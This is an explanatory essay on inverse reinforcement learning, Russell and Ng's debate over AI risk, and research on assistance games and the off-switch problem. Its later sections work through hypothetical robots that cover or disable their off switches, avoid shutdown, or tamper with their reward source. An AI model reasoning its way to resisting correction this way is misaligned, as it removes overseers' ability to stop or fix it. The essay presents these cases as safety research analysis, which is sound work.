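Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, set the reward for these stunts partly by inverse reinforcement learning and partly by hand. The reward had 24 features, such as errors in position and sudden changes to the controls. The team recorded a pilot's flight and ran the 2004 algorithm to find the weights. Its intermediate weights were "often unsafe to fly", which hadn't mattered in a driving simulator but was a problem for a real 13-pound helicopter. The team therefore looked for the features on which the computer's flight differed most from the pilot's and adjusted those weights by hand. For the flip, they spent about an hour choosing weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it didn't do when the pilot flew it, so they increased the penalty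 for sudden changes to the controls.

The team also used the pilot's flights to model the helicopter's dynamics, meaning how it responds to the controls. They then found a controller that worked in simulation and tried it on the real helicopter. If it failed, they added the new flight data, refitted the model and tried again. They never needed more than three rounds. The leading methods for collecting data for such models would have crashed the helicopter, because they deliberately tried manoeuvres whose outcome was uncertain.

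The model for the flips came entirely from five minutes of upright flight, because the sensors were much less accurate upside down. The model still worked in inverted flight because the team had built in some physics. Apart from gravity, the forces on a helicopter, measured relative to its own body, don't depend on which way up it is. The data had a gap, as in the pedestrian case, but here the engineers knew about it and knew how to fill it with physics.

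The helicopter performed a "tail-in funnel", flying sideways in a circle with its tail pointing at the centre. It completed twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres, while expert pilots can keep that up for one or two circuits at most.

### From rewards to flight paths

Stanford announced the next stage of this work in *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008). The helicopters learned from another helicopter that an expert pilot, Garett Oku, flew by radio control. The learning program had to work out the ideal flight path Oku was aiming for, because replaying his stick movements would not have been enough, as Ng explained to UPI (2008).

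*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes how a helicopter learned aerobatics from a human pilot's demonstrations. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the team kept roughly the best five flights. None was perfect, but their errors differed. The program treated each flight as an inaccurate copy of one intended path, faster in some places and slower in others, and estimated the path that best explained them all. A plain average would have failed, because the pilot reached the same point of the manoeuvre at different times, and because the average of several flyable paths may not be flyable. The team also added hints like those an instructor gives, such as that the helicopter should stay in one place during a flip.

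The reward then became a penalty for leaving the path, and the team found that a fairly wide range of such penalties worked. In a loose sense this was still inverse reinforcement learning, since the program inferred what the pilot was trying to do from his imperfect attempts. But it inferred a path instead of the reward weights behind it, and the 2010 paper discusses inverse reinforcement learning under related work. A path specifies where the helicopter should be at each moment, but not why. A pilot would break off a loop if someone walked onto the field, but a penalty for leaving the path gives the computer no reason to do that. That responsibility stayed with a safety pilot, who had to hold down a switch on the transmitter for the computer to fly.

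Much of the improvement came from modelling the helicopter's dynamics more accurately. During violent manoeuvres, the general model's predictions of vertical acceleration could be off by three times the acceleration due to gravity, partly because it left out the air that the helicopter stirs up. The team used the demonstrations to learn a separate correction for each moment of each manoeuvre, without modelling the air directly. Each correction is accurate only near the path of that manoeuvre.

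The team measured success mainly by how closely the helicopter followed the intended path. The typical position error was 3.29 metres on the helicopter's first attempt at a complete airshow, and fell to 1.75 metres after the team used data from the computer's own flights to improve the model. In the "tic-toc", the helicopter swings back and forth with its tail towards the ground, like an upside-down pendulum. The team repeatedly failed to fly this manoeuvre along a path they designed by hand, but succeeded on the first attempt with a learned path. The helicopter also landed 25 times with its engine off, without damage. The pilot agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

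One manoeuvre, "chaos", went beyond its demonstrations. The helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis, but the pilot demonstrated only the flips. The engineers specified the spin themselves, by rewriting the control problem so that the direction of the nose no longer mattered and then setting a spin of 320 degrees per second.

### Finding the fault

Ng later taught engineers a general way to find out why such a system performs badly, which he calls the Optimization Verification test in *Machine Learning Yearning*. One of his examples is a computer-controlled helicopter that flies a manoeuvre worse than a human pilot does. The engineer compares the scores that the reward function gives the two flights. If the human's flight scores higher, the reward function has ranked them correctly and the fault lies in the learning algorithm, which failed to find a flight as good.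 If the computer's flight scores at least as high, the reward function is wrong.

The test treats a misspecified reward as one of several possible faults that an engineer can find and fix. This fits how the helicopter team worked. For example, they traced the oscillating flip to a penalty that was too small, and raised it. But the test requires an example of good performance and someone who can tell that it is better. It also detects only faults that affect the scores being compared. Neither the human nor the computer encounters a pedestrian on the highway, so the test would not detect a problem with a pedestrian weight of zero.

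The team relied on testing for safety as well. Their control method had some standard mathematical guarantees of stability, but these didn't cover, for example, changes in the helicopter's mass or engine. Abbeel and colleagues were confident because of the many successful flights and the simulator tests, and they pointed out that people have no other guarantee for human pilots either. That was reasonable for a model helicopter, where a failure would at worst destroy the aircraft over an airfield and a pilot was ready to take the controls. The experiments provide no evidence about systems whose failures nobody could survive or stop.

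In his interview with Stanford News, Ng distinguished specialised AI, which he called "automation on steroids", from general AI, which he said might be hundreds or thousands of years away. This forecast was separate from his helicopter work, which he could have done in the same way if he had expected general AI within ten years.

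## The open letter and the Mars remark, 2015

While Ng was teaching helicopters to fly, Russell's question about what success in AI would mean remained at the back of his textbook, in a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" that mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. In *Human Compatible*, Russell traces the question to a David Lodge novel in which an aspiring literary theorist asks a panel of famous critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them. The question dismays the critics, who have thought mostly about winning the argument. Russell felt AI researchers, who had always aimed at human-level or superhuman AI, were in a similar position.

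### Russell's public warnings

By his own account, Russell became convinced by 2013 that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. When the textbook's third edition came out in 2010, many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but most were outside the field. He gives no single reason for his change of mind, but the same chapter describes dramatic advances in speech recognition, image recognition and translation from about 2011. They came from deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons on a great deal of data. Quanta Magazine linked his growing urgency to the speed of progress. He told its reporter that if a newborn baby learned Atari games as fast as DQN had, "you would think it was possessed".

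Russell reached this conviction thirteen years after his paper with Ng on inverse reinforcement learning. The theorems about rewards had been available all that time, so they can't explain why he became alarmed when he did. More probably, he became alarmed because he changed his estimate of how capable machines would become. Ng saw the same progress even more closely while helping to produce it at Google and then at Baidu, but he did not become alarmed.

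Russell first presented his ideas publicly in November 2013, at an art gallery in south London, to an audience of mostly retired people. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, people learn to travel faster than light, aliens arrive, or people invent superintelligent AI. He picked AI because it could help people avoid physical catastrophes and achieve eternal life and faster-than-light travel, if those are possible.

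The following April, American cinemas showed *Transcendence*, a film in which anti-AI activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor. Russell shrank down in his seat as he watched it. That month, he and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published an article prompted by the film. Russell later wrote that from then on he was publicly committed to the view that his field posed a potential risk to humanity.

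In *Stephen Hawking*, The Independent's version of the article for British readers, the four scientists argue that no physical law stops people from building something that computes better than a human brain. Machines with superhuman intelligence could then repeatedly improve their own design. The scientists say AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on whether anyone can. They compare humanity to people who learn that aliens will arrive in a few decades and reply that they will leave the lights on. The article doesn't mention badly specified objectives, which a year later Russell was calling the most convincing reason for concern.

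Russell also had a favourite story about experts who dismiss a technology in their own field. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a comment on Edge.org, alludes to it in its title, and he told it in Scientific American. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about his own subject, but AI experts have also been too optimistic about theirs. In the 1950s, the field's founders thought that a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on problems such as language and self-improvement in one summer.

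### The letter

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, announced an open letter on AI research on 11 January 2015, as Galef reported in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). Russell had drafted it and was the first to sign. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is much milder than Russell's article with Hawking. It recommends more research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and refers to "potential pitfalls" without mentioning extinction or superintelligence. The recommended research ranges from economics and law to computer security, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) gave many examples in an article with the same title. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for grants from money Elon Musk donated for such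 work.

Ng is not among the 86 people the institute lists as prominent signatories. As Baidu's chief scientist, he would have fitted in well on the list, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the three founders of DeepMind. He probably didn't sign, but his absence doesn't prove it, because more than 8,000 people signed.

His signature would not have revealed much about his view of extinction anyway, because a person could sign the letter out of concern about jobs or a desire for more reliable software. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, signed it. He later surveyed experts about when superintelligence would arrive and used their answers to argue that it was not a threat to humanity. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, says he treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond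 the foreseeable horizon.

In his interview with Quanta Magazine that spring, Russell said that AI should be "provably aligned" with human values. He admitted that he had chosen the phrase to provoke, since human values may always remain partly mysterious. He hoped for a proof that a machine had learned the basics of those values and so could not be very harmful. When the interviewer asked how a machine would learn human values, he offered inverse reinforcement learning as one answer.

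Russell had much more data in mind than the two minutes of pedestrian-free driving from which Ng's program had learned each style. He pointed out that books, films and the web contain an enormous amount of information about what people do and how others react to it, including "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". A machine that had learned from newspaper reports of trials for dangerous driving would have some evidence about pedestrians, even if it had never encountered one on the road. Russell didn't claim that this would be enough. He said he didn't yet know whether more intelligent systems would need better and better value functions, or whether a system that behaved well would continue to do so as it became more capable.

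### Ng's remark and its repetitions

In February 2015, the news site Fusion interviewed Ng about warnings from Musk and Hawking that AI might wipe out the human race. Splinter republished the interview in *The case against killer robots*. Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, Mars might be crowded and polluted, and people might be dying there, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

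People usually quote the Mars remark as a claim about timing, but Ng made several other claims in the same interview. He saw no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues were writing to software that turns evil. He said computers were becoming more intelligent, but most people he talked to did not think this was leading to sentience or consciousness. AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but that was too far away for him to know how to work on it productively. He worried more about jobs, because he thought machines could displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers.

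He also thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms", and offered machine translation as evidence. Translation programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. Four years later, Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* that machines matched or exceeded people at translation by some measures. Ng was still right that people learn from far less data, but relying on large amounts of data had worked better than his example suggested.

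In December 2015, Ng repeated his overpopulation remark with Alpha Centauri in place of Mars, at a symposium during NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Krakovna (2015), one of the symposium's organisers, reported it in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*. Ng also said there that research on long-term AI safety was not his cup of tea, but that someone should be doing it. This was a concession, because in February he had spoken as if there were nothing useful to do.

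Ng repeated his Mars comparison in March 2016, the day after a Google program won the first game of its Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quoted him as saying that he didn't object to committees on killer robots, "but I don't want to be on it". He expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years, and suggested a basic income or paying people to study. Lynch (2017) reported that he used the comparison again at Stanford's business school and complained that talk of evil AI was distracting from job losses. During the disputes over regulation in 2023 and 2024, he gave further estimates of how far off human-level AI was.

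At the 2016 conference, Ng also discussed a self-driving car that meets a construction worker directing traffic with hand gestures, which a human driver would understand but the car might not. He suggested giving the worker a Wi-Fi beacon or some other signal that the car could read. So he knew that machines can fail to understand what people want, and he proposed changing the surroundings so that the car wouldn't have to. That can work on a building site, because the engineers know which signal the car has to receive, but it still requires someone to think of the construction worker beforehand.

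### Malice, sentience and the off switch

Much of what Ng said in 2015 is compatible with Russell's argument. Russell can agree that software will not turn evil, because a system with the wrong objective can do harm without ill will or sentience. The simulated bicycle had neither, and it rode in circles instead of toward the goal because doing so earned the reward its designers had written.

A more capable machine could resist its owner in the same way. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering coffee and no reward for anything else. On one morning in five, its owner switches it off on the way because it is about to step on the cat. If it leaves the switch alone, its average reward is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it covers the switch, it loses 1 but always delivers the coffee, so it gets 10 − 1 = 9. The robot therefore earns more by covering the switch, even if it has no fear of being switched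 off and no ill will.

An engineer who saw this happen could add a penalty of more than 1 for covering the switch, much as Ng's team raised the penalty for sudden movements of the helicopter's controls. The robot might then avoid interruption by delivering the coffee before its owner woke up, and the engineer would have to prevent that as well. An earlier version of the robot, too limited to foresee being switched off, would never cover the switch, so testing it would not reveal the problem.

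In the Quanta interview, Russell used DQN to argue that a machine's limits matter as much as its reward. A program that maximises a score might do best by tampering with whatever produces the score, which researchers call wire-heading. DQN could not do this because it could act only inside the game and had no robot arm to open the console. Russell considered wire-heading a serious problem for a machine that could act in the real world. Ng was therefore right that the software of 2015 was not about to turn against anyone, but Russell was worried about later systems.

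At the end of the Fusion interview, Ng predicted that later systems would have so much computing "muscle" that people would no longer understand how the systems reached a new move or conclusion, and that the results would look like sparks of brilliance. He was talking about creativity, but an engineer who can't follow how a machine chose an action will also find it harder to tell whether the action is brilliant or harmful before seeing the result.

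Russell can also accept Ng's worry about jobs. His 2014 article with Hawking predicted "great dislocation" in the economy and warned of the danger of losing control. But he has to reject Ng's claims that this danger is distant enough to leave safely for later and that nobody could do useful work on it yet.

### Russell's reply

Russell answered Ng in *Human Compatible*, in a chapter about people who dismiss the risk. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he says that when to start on a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068. Governments would start at once, because no one could know in advance how much time they would need.

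Russell also rejected the Mars comparison itself. It is persuasive partly because nobody is about to move billions of people to Mars. But companies and governments were already putting huge resources into more capable AI. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, eat or drink there.

Unlike the asteroid, superintelligence has no known date of arrival, but Russell's reasoning doesn't need one. Suppose it would take 40 years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and someone is 90% confident that superintelligence is 300 years away but thinks there is a 10% chance that it will arrive in 50. If researchers start now, they finish in time in both cases. If they wait 20 years, there is a 10% chance that they will finish ten years too late. Russell could therefore grant that Ng's estimate of centuries was probably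 right and deny only that anyone could be nearly certain of it.

Ng had little basis for near certainty, given his own view of forecasting. At the symposium in December 2015, he argued that even superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, couldn't see five years ahead, so longer forecasts were useless. Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics at Imperial College London, replied that someone who knows nothing about what happens after five years can't rule out general AI in 20. For the same reason, that person can't say it is hundreds of years away. Ng did say "maybe" and "I don't know" when he gave that figure to Fusion, but he still relied on it when he said the problem was too distant to work on.

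Other researchers expected human-level AI much sooner. In a 2013 survey described by the magazine Skeptic, the median answer from leading AI experts was a 50% chance that, by 2050, AI could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They also gave a 50% chance that it would greatly surpass everyone in most professions within another 30 years. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) warns against trusting such dates, because AI scientists are experts at building practical systems but have a mixed record as forecasters. The warning applies to Russell and Ng as much as to the people surveyed. Russell estimated in Scientific American that there were probably decades in which to plan.

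Russell's Mars comparison describes what companies are doing more fairly than Ng's, but it assumes that the travellers would set off without noticing the lack of air. Real engineers would discover this on an early test flight, and Ng could reply that AI developers will also discover their mistakes on small systems, while they can still correct them. That reply works for faults that appear in small systems, but not for the robot that starts covering its off switch only once it can foresee its owner's behaviour.

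### Whether anyone could work on it in 2015

Ng called the work unproductive because he thought human-level AI would need algorithms nobody had yet invented. Russell agreed that several breakthroughs were still missing. Research on how to control an unknown kind of machine may be useless when the machine arrives, so an early start helps only if some of the research still applies.

But there were problems that researchers could already study. At the symposium where Ng spoke about Alpha Centauri, Shane Legg of DeepMind recommended several, including how to keep a system's goals stable, how to make a system that people can interrupt, and how to contain one during testing. Legg didn't think that advanced AI was an imminent danger, and he considered the media's picture of it overblown, but he still wanted more people to work on these problems.

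Russell told Quanta about another line of work, in which engineers write a cautious mathematical description of the world, for example that an aeroplane's acceleration always stays within certain limits, and then prove that an air traffic control program will prevent collisions. The proof holds for real aeroplanes as long as they stay within those limits. He said this approach might fail for advanced AI. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If an AI system could rewrite itself as any program, nobody could prove that every version would be safe. Russell said researchers knew little about how far a real system's experience would change the way it rewrote itself.

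Inverse reinforcement learning was also available, with working algorithms and well-known gaps to fill, and Ng's own group had used it on a real helicopter. Ng therefore had some of the best evidence against the claim that nobody could work productively on teaching machines what people want. He may not have seen the connection, because he was answering a question about machines that turn evil, and his helicopter research was about flying well.

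The research that followed included assistance games, which Russell and his colleagues had developed by 2019. In this model, a machine serves a person's preferences without knowing them at the start. Other researchers trained systems on people's comparisons of the systems' behaviour, a method that companies later used on language models. These results refute the claim that nobody could make progress in 2015, but Ng's suspicion that the work would have little to do with superintelligence remains untested because no superintelligence exists.

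By the end of 2015, Russell and Ng were giving more similar practical advice than their analogies suggest. Russell ended his chapter on the debate with a quotation in which both sceptics and believers want a few bright people to start working on the problem, and neither group wants panic or a ban on AI research. Ng had said much the same at NIPS, and Russell's letter had asked only for research. They still disagreed about how urgent the work was, and Ng did not want to do it himself.

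## Russell's use of the method: machines that are unsure what people want

In 2016, the year he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, Russell took up the work that Ng had said someone else should do. He and three Berkeley colleagues, including Ng's former student Pieter Abbeel, published two papers on machines that serve a person without knowing at first what she wants. The Future of Life Institute, which had published Russell's open letter the year before, paid for part of the research. Russell built his proposal in *Human Compatible* on these two papers.

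### From wrong objectives to loss of control

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a short essay that restates the book's case, Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. His argument has roughly these premises:

1. People will eventually build machines that are much better than people at achieving objectives in the real world.
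2. The objective that people give such a machine will leave out or misstate something they value.
3. Whatever its objective, a machine is usually more likely to achieve it if nobody switches the machine off or changes the objective.
4. A machine much more capable than people can stop them from doing either.

If all of this is true, people lose control of the machine, and it keeps pursuing an objective they didn't intend. The argument also assumes that nobody fixes the fault while the machine is still weak enough to correct.

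Only the claim about objectives draws much on inverse reinforcement learning. Russell had seen that a small bonus can ruin a bicycle's behaviour, and that many reward functions can fit the same record of actions. In his 2014 comment on Edge.org, he explained that leaving a variable out of an objective can do great harm, because a machine that maximises a function of some variables will often push the others to extreme values if that helps even slightly. For example, a robot that has to deliver coffee quickly, and has no term for money in its objective, will pay any price to save a second.

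Ordinary decision theory implies that staying switched on is an advantage, as in the example of the robot covering its off switch. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as Russell put it in slides from the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell Workshop* (2017).

The claims about capability are forecasts. Russell quotes Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people's "feeble powers" and eventually take control. Turing made that forecast 49 years before Ng and Russell published their algorithms, and the algorithms don't make it any more or less likely to come true. The danger of giving a machine the wrong reward depends heavily on that forecast. Ng's team got some of its helicopter's reward weights wrong, but the helicopter could not stop the safety pilot from taking over. Ng can therefore accept everything Russell learned from inverse reinforcement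 learning and still reject Russell's conclusion.

Russell's clearest present-day example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. This software is usually designed to maximise clicks. He argues that it learns to change its users so that their clicks become easier to predict, and that this may contribute to polarisation. The example supports his claim about misstated objectives but doesn't illustrate a loss of control, since the companies can still change the software.

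### From watching people to helping them

If people can't write down everything they value, a machine might learn it by watching them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why inverse reinforcement learning alone is not enough. A robot that watched someone get her morning coffee would learn that coffee is valuable, and if it adopted her reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising *her* reward, which it can do better as it learns what she values.

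The harder problem is that the standard method assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare beans are and let it try, even if the first cup is bad. The standard method treats each of these actions as an inefficient attempt to get coffee.

The alternative that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed is now usually called an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a robot. The person's preferences are a parameter, θ. Both players know which values of θ are possible and how probable each one is, but only the person knows which is hers. At each step both see the state, choose an action and receive the same reward:

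R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here, s is the state, aᴴ is the human's action and aᴿ is the robot's. Since the robot's reward depends on the human's θ, the robot does better if it learns θ, and the human does better if she helps it learn. Nobody has to program teaching or learning as separate goals.

In the paper's example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If her θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 to her, while one of each is worth 1. An expert who ignored the robot would therefore make two staples. A robot that expects this would infer that θ is between 0 and 0.5, take the average of 0.25 and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her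 own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Making one of each therefore no longer shows that she values both kinds exactly equally, and a robot following its part of the strategy takes this into account.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated grid with several areas of reward. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that area was. A demonstrator that chose its route to be informative also visited the other good area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward settings, robots that learned from informative routes did better on every measure. The informative demonstrators were programs that had an exact model of how the robot would interpret their routes, which real teachers rarely have.

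Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning is a special case of this model in which the person demonstrates first and the robot then works alone. In the general game, the robot keeps learning while it works. A passenger who shouts when her car fails to slow down for a pedestrian gives it information that a two-minute demonstration of highway driving could not. The car can use this information only if its designers included preferences about pedestrians among the possible values of θ.

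In *Human Compatible* Russell condensed the approach into three principles:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it doesn't know for certain what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, in the end, from what people do.

Quanta Magazine (2020) compared Russell's principles to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. But one of Asimov's laws requires a robot to protect its own existence. Russell gives the machine no interests of its own, so it has a reason to stay switched on only if that is good for people.

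### The off switch, with numbers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem of control to a single decision. A robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or tell a person what it intends to do and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Acting at once stands for every way of avoiding human control, including disabling the switch.

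In the book, Russell describes a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the robot assigns a 70% chance that the booking is worth 40 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −60. Booking at once is worth (0.7 × 40) − (0.3 × 60) = 10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks first and lets her switch it off, and she always judges correctly, it makes the booking only when she benefits. Asking is therefore worth 0.7 × 40 = 28 on average, the most of the three options.

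The robot defers because her decision is evidence of what the booking is worth to her, not because it follows a rule to obey. If a power cut stopped the robot half the time, whatever the booking was worth, waiting would be worth only 5, compared with 10 for acting at once. The paper's main theorem shows more generally that if the person is rational, the robot never loses by deferring, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action might be good for her and might also be bad.

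People make mistakes, which lowers the value of asking. If the owner gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, she approves a good booking with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3. Asking is then worth (0.7 × 0.7 × 40) − (0.3 × 0.3 × 60) = 14.2, still more than the 10 from booking without asking. If she is wrong 40% of the time, asking is worth only 9.6, so the robot books the hotel without asking. The robot stops asking when her error rate passes about 39%.

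As the robot becomes more confident, it needs a better judge:

| Robot's confidence that the booking is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking someone who never errs | Error rate above which the robot acts without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 28 | 39% |
| 90% | 30 | 36 | 14% |
| 99% | 39 | 39.6 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 0% |

*The Off-Switch Game* also proves that a robot that is completely certain what people want will bypass anyone who ever makes a mistake. Bypassing a person can be right, and the paper gives an example. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch, because the car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

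People tend to take more care when more is at stake, so assuming a constant error rate is a little unfair to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore assumed that the person lets an action worth U go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 40, the hotel's owner would refuse a good booking 27% of the time but approve a bad one only 18% of the time, and asking would be worth about 17. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that five statistics are enough to determine what the robot will do.

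A robot designed to stay permanently unsure of its owner's wishes would ignore good evidence about them, making it less useful to her. In the paper's simulations, this loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a robot will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. Designers therefore have to make the robot's uncertainty match what it doesn't know.

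### Inferring preferences from people who make mistakes

Both the theorem and the hotel calculation assume that the robot knows how often and in what way the person errs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the robot can't learn this from her behaviour alone.

A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and how she goes about getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the latter her *planner*, which includes her biases and mistakes. Suppose a woman drinks instant coffee every morning. She may like it and be good at getting what she likes. She may have no preferences and drink it regardless. Or she may hate it and reliably choose whatever she hates most. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observing her for longer would not show which is right, but a machine that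 accepted the third would try to keep the coffee away from her.

This is worse than the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found in 2000. An observer can reduce that ambiguity by watching the person in other environments, but a new environment can't show whether the person acted on a wish or made a mistake that led to the same action. Without any assumption about how the person turns goals into actions, every possible reward function fits the behavior.

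Scientists usually deal with such cases by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes what the person wants and how she chooses. Turning "likes coffee and chooses well" into "hates coffee and chooses badly" takes two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. The explanation in which she has no preferences takes little more than a list of what she does. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe her biases in detail. It would have to include facts like those from one experiment, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

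Armstrong and Mindermann proved the minus-sign result, assuming a reasonable programming language, but they say that they only conjecture that realistic explanations are longer. They also saw "no reason for despair". People often agree on how to interpret each other's behaviour, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A designer could build some of those assumptions into the machine.

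Russell accepts that people are imperfectly rational and says assistance games can allow for it. The off-switch paper does so with β, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say the designer must supply. Their result doesn't refute the assistance game, but it means Russell's third principle can't work by itself, because a machine can learn about people's preferences from what they do only if it already has some idea of how preferences lead to actions.

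The designer's model of how people behave may be wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, who had worked with Russell on the ambiguity of rewards, study how far real behaviour can differ from the assumed model before the inferred reward goes wrong. The impatient coffee drinker, whose discount factor is 0.7, makes instant because it is quicker, although she likes fresh coffee much better. A robot that knows instant is worth 6 to her but assumes a factor of 0.9 will conclude that fresh coffee is worth at most about 7.4 to her, when its real value is 10. Watching her for another month would only make the robot more confident in this estimate. It may well bring her instant even when both are ready.

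Skalse and Abate continued this work in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The problem matters for the off switch as well as for the breakfast example, because a confident robot overrides its owner sooner (see the table above), whether or not its confidence is justified.

### Whether the machine goes on deferring

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how a single programming error could make a robot ignore a person's instructions. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, with equal chances. One robot in ten has a plus sign in its code where there should be a minus, so it calculates that the risky action is worth 54 when θ is 1. Since 2 and 54 are both more than 1, the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it to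 do.

That leads to disaster in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The other 95% can add at most 1.9 to the average, so she would be better off without the robot. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. The robot is still unsure whether θ is 0 or 1, but it is certain of the sign, which it has wrong.

Carey then tried some repairs:

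- If the programmers force the robot to obey the switch, the average result rises to 0.9. But a faulty robot that can avoid the place where people are able to switch it off will do so.
- If they give it a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly.
- If they set the reward so that the robot gains nothing either way, the slightest advantage is enough to make it avoid the switch, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

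Russell recommended a small, simple module that engineers can check rigorously and that can shut the system down even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module. He thought engineers could design such a system within the framework of assistance games. The module is much like the switch on the helicopter's transmitter, which worked whatever reward weights Ng's team had chosen, though the helicopter had no way of avoiding the switch.

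Russell's colleagues did not dispute the point. *The Off-Switch Game* had already listed errors in the robot's model as a subject for future work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda that Andrew Critch of Russell's centre wrote with David Krueger, cites Carey's result without objection.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found and that funded Carey's work, has a more general objection. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that, besides acting, asking or shutting down, an uncertain machine can prevent people from switching it off, learn everything it can about their preferences, and then act on what it has learned.

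Suppose the hotel robot's owner is wrong 10% of the time, so asking her is worth 23.4. The robot could instead disable its switch and then find out for certain what she wants by reading her old travel diaries, which would reduce the payoff by 1. That is worth 28 − 1 = 27, so the robot disables the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this possibility in their conclusion. Their model treats the switch as the only source of information, and they wrote that with other sources the robot might disable it, learn, and then decide.

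In this example the owner has little reason to complain, since the robot ends up booking what she wants. The danger arises if the robot reads the diaries with the wrong model of human behaviour and reaches the wrong answer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical machine whose designers wanted it to learn human preferences but only partly succeeded. Its goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It has some reason to listen to people, but only until it finds out that the colour is red.

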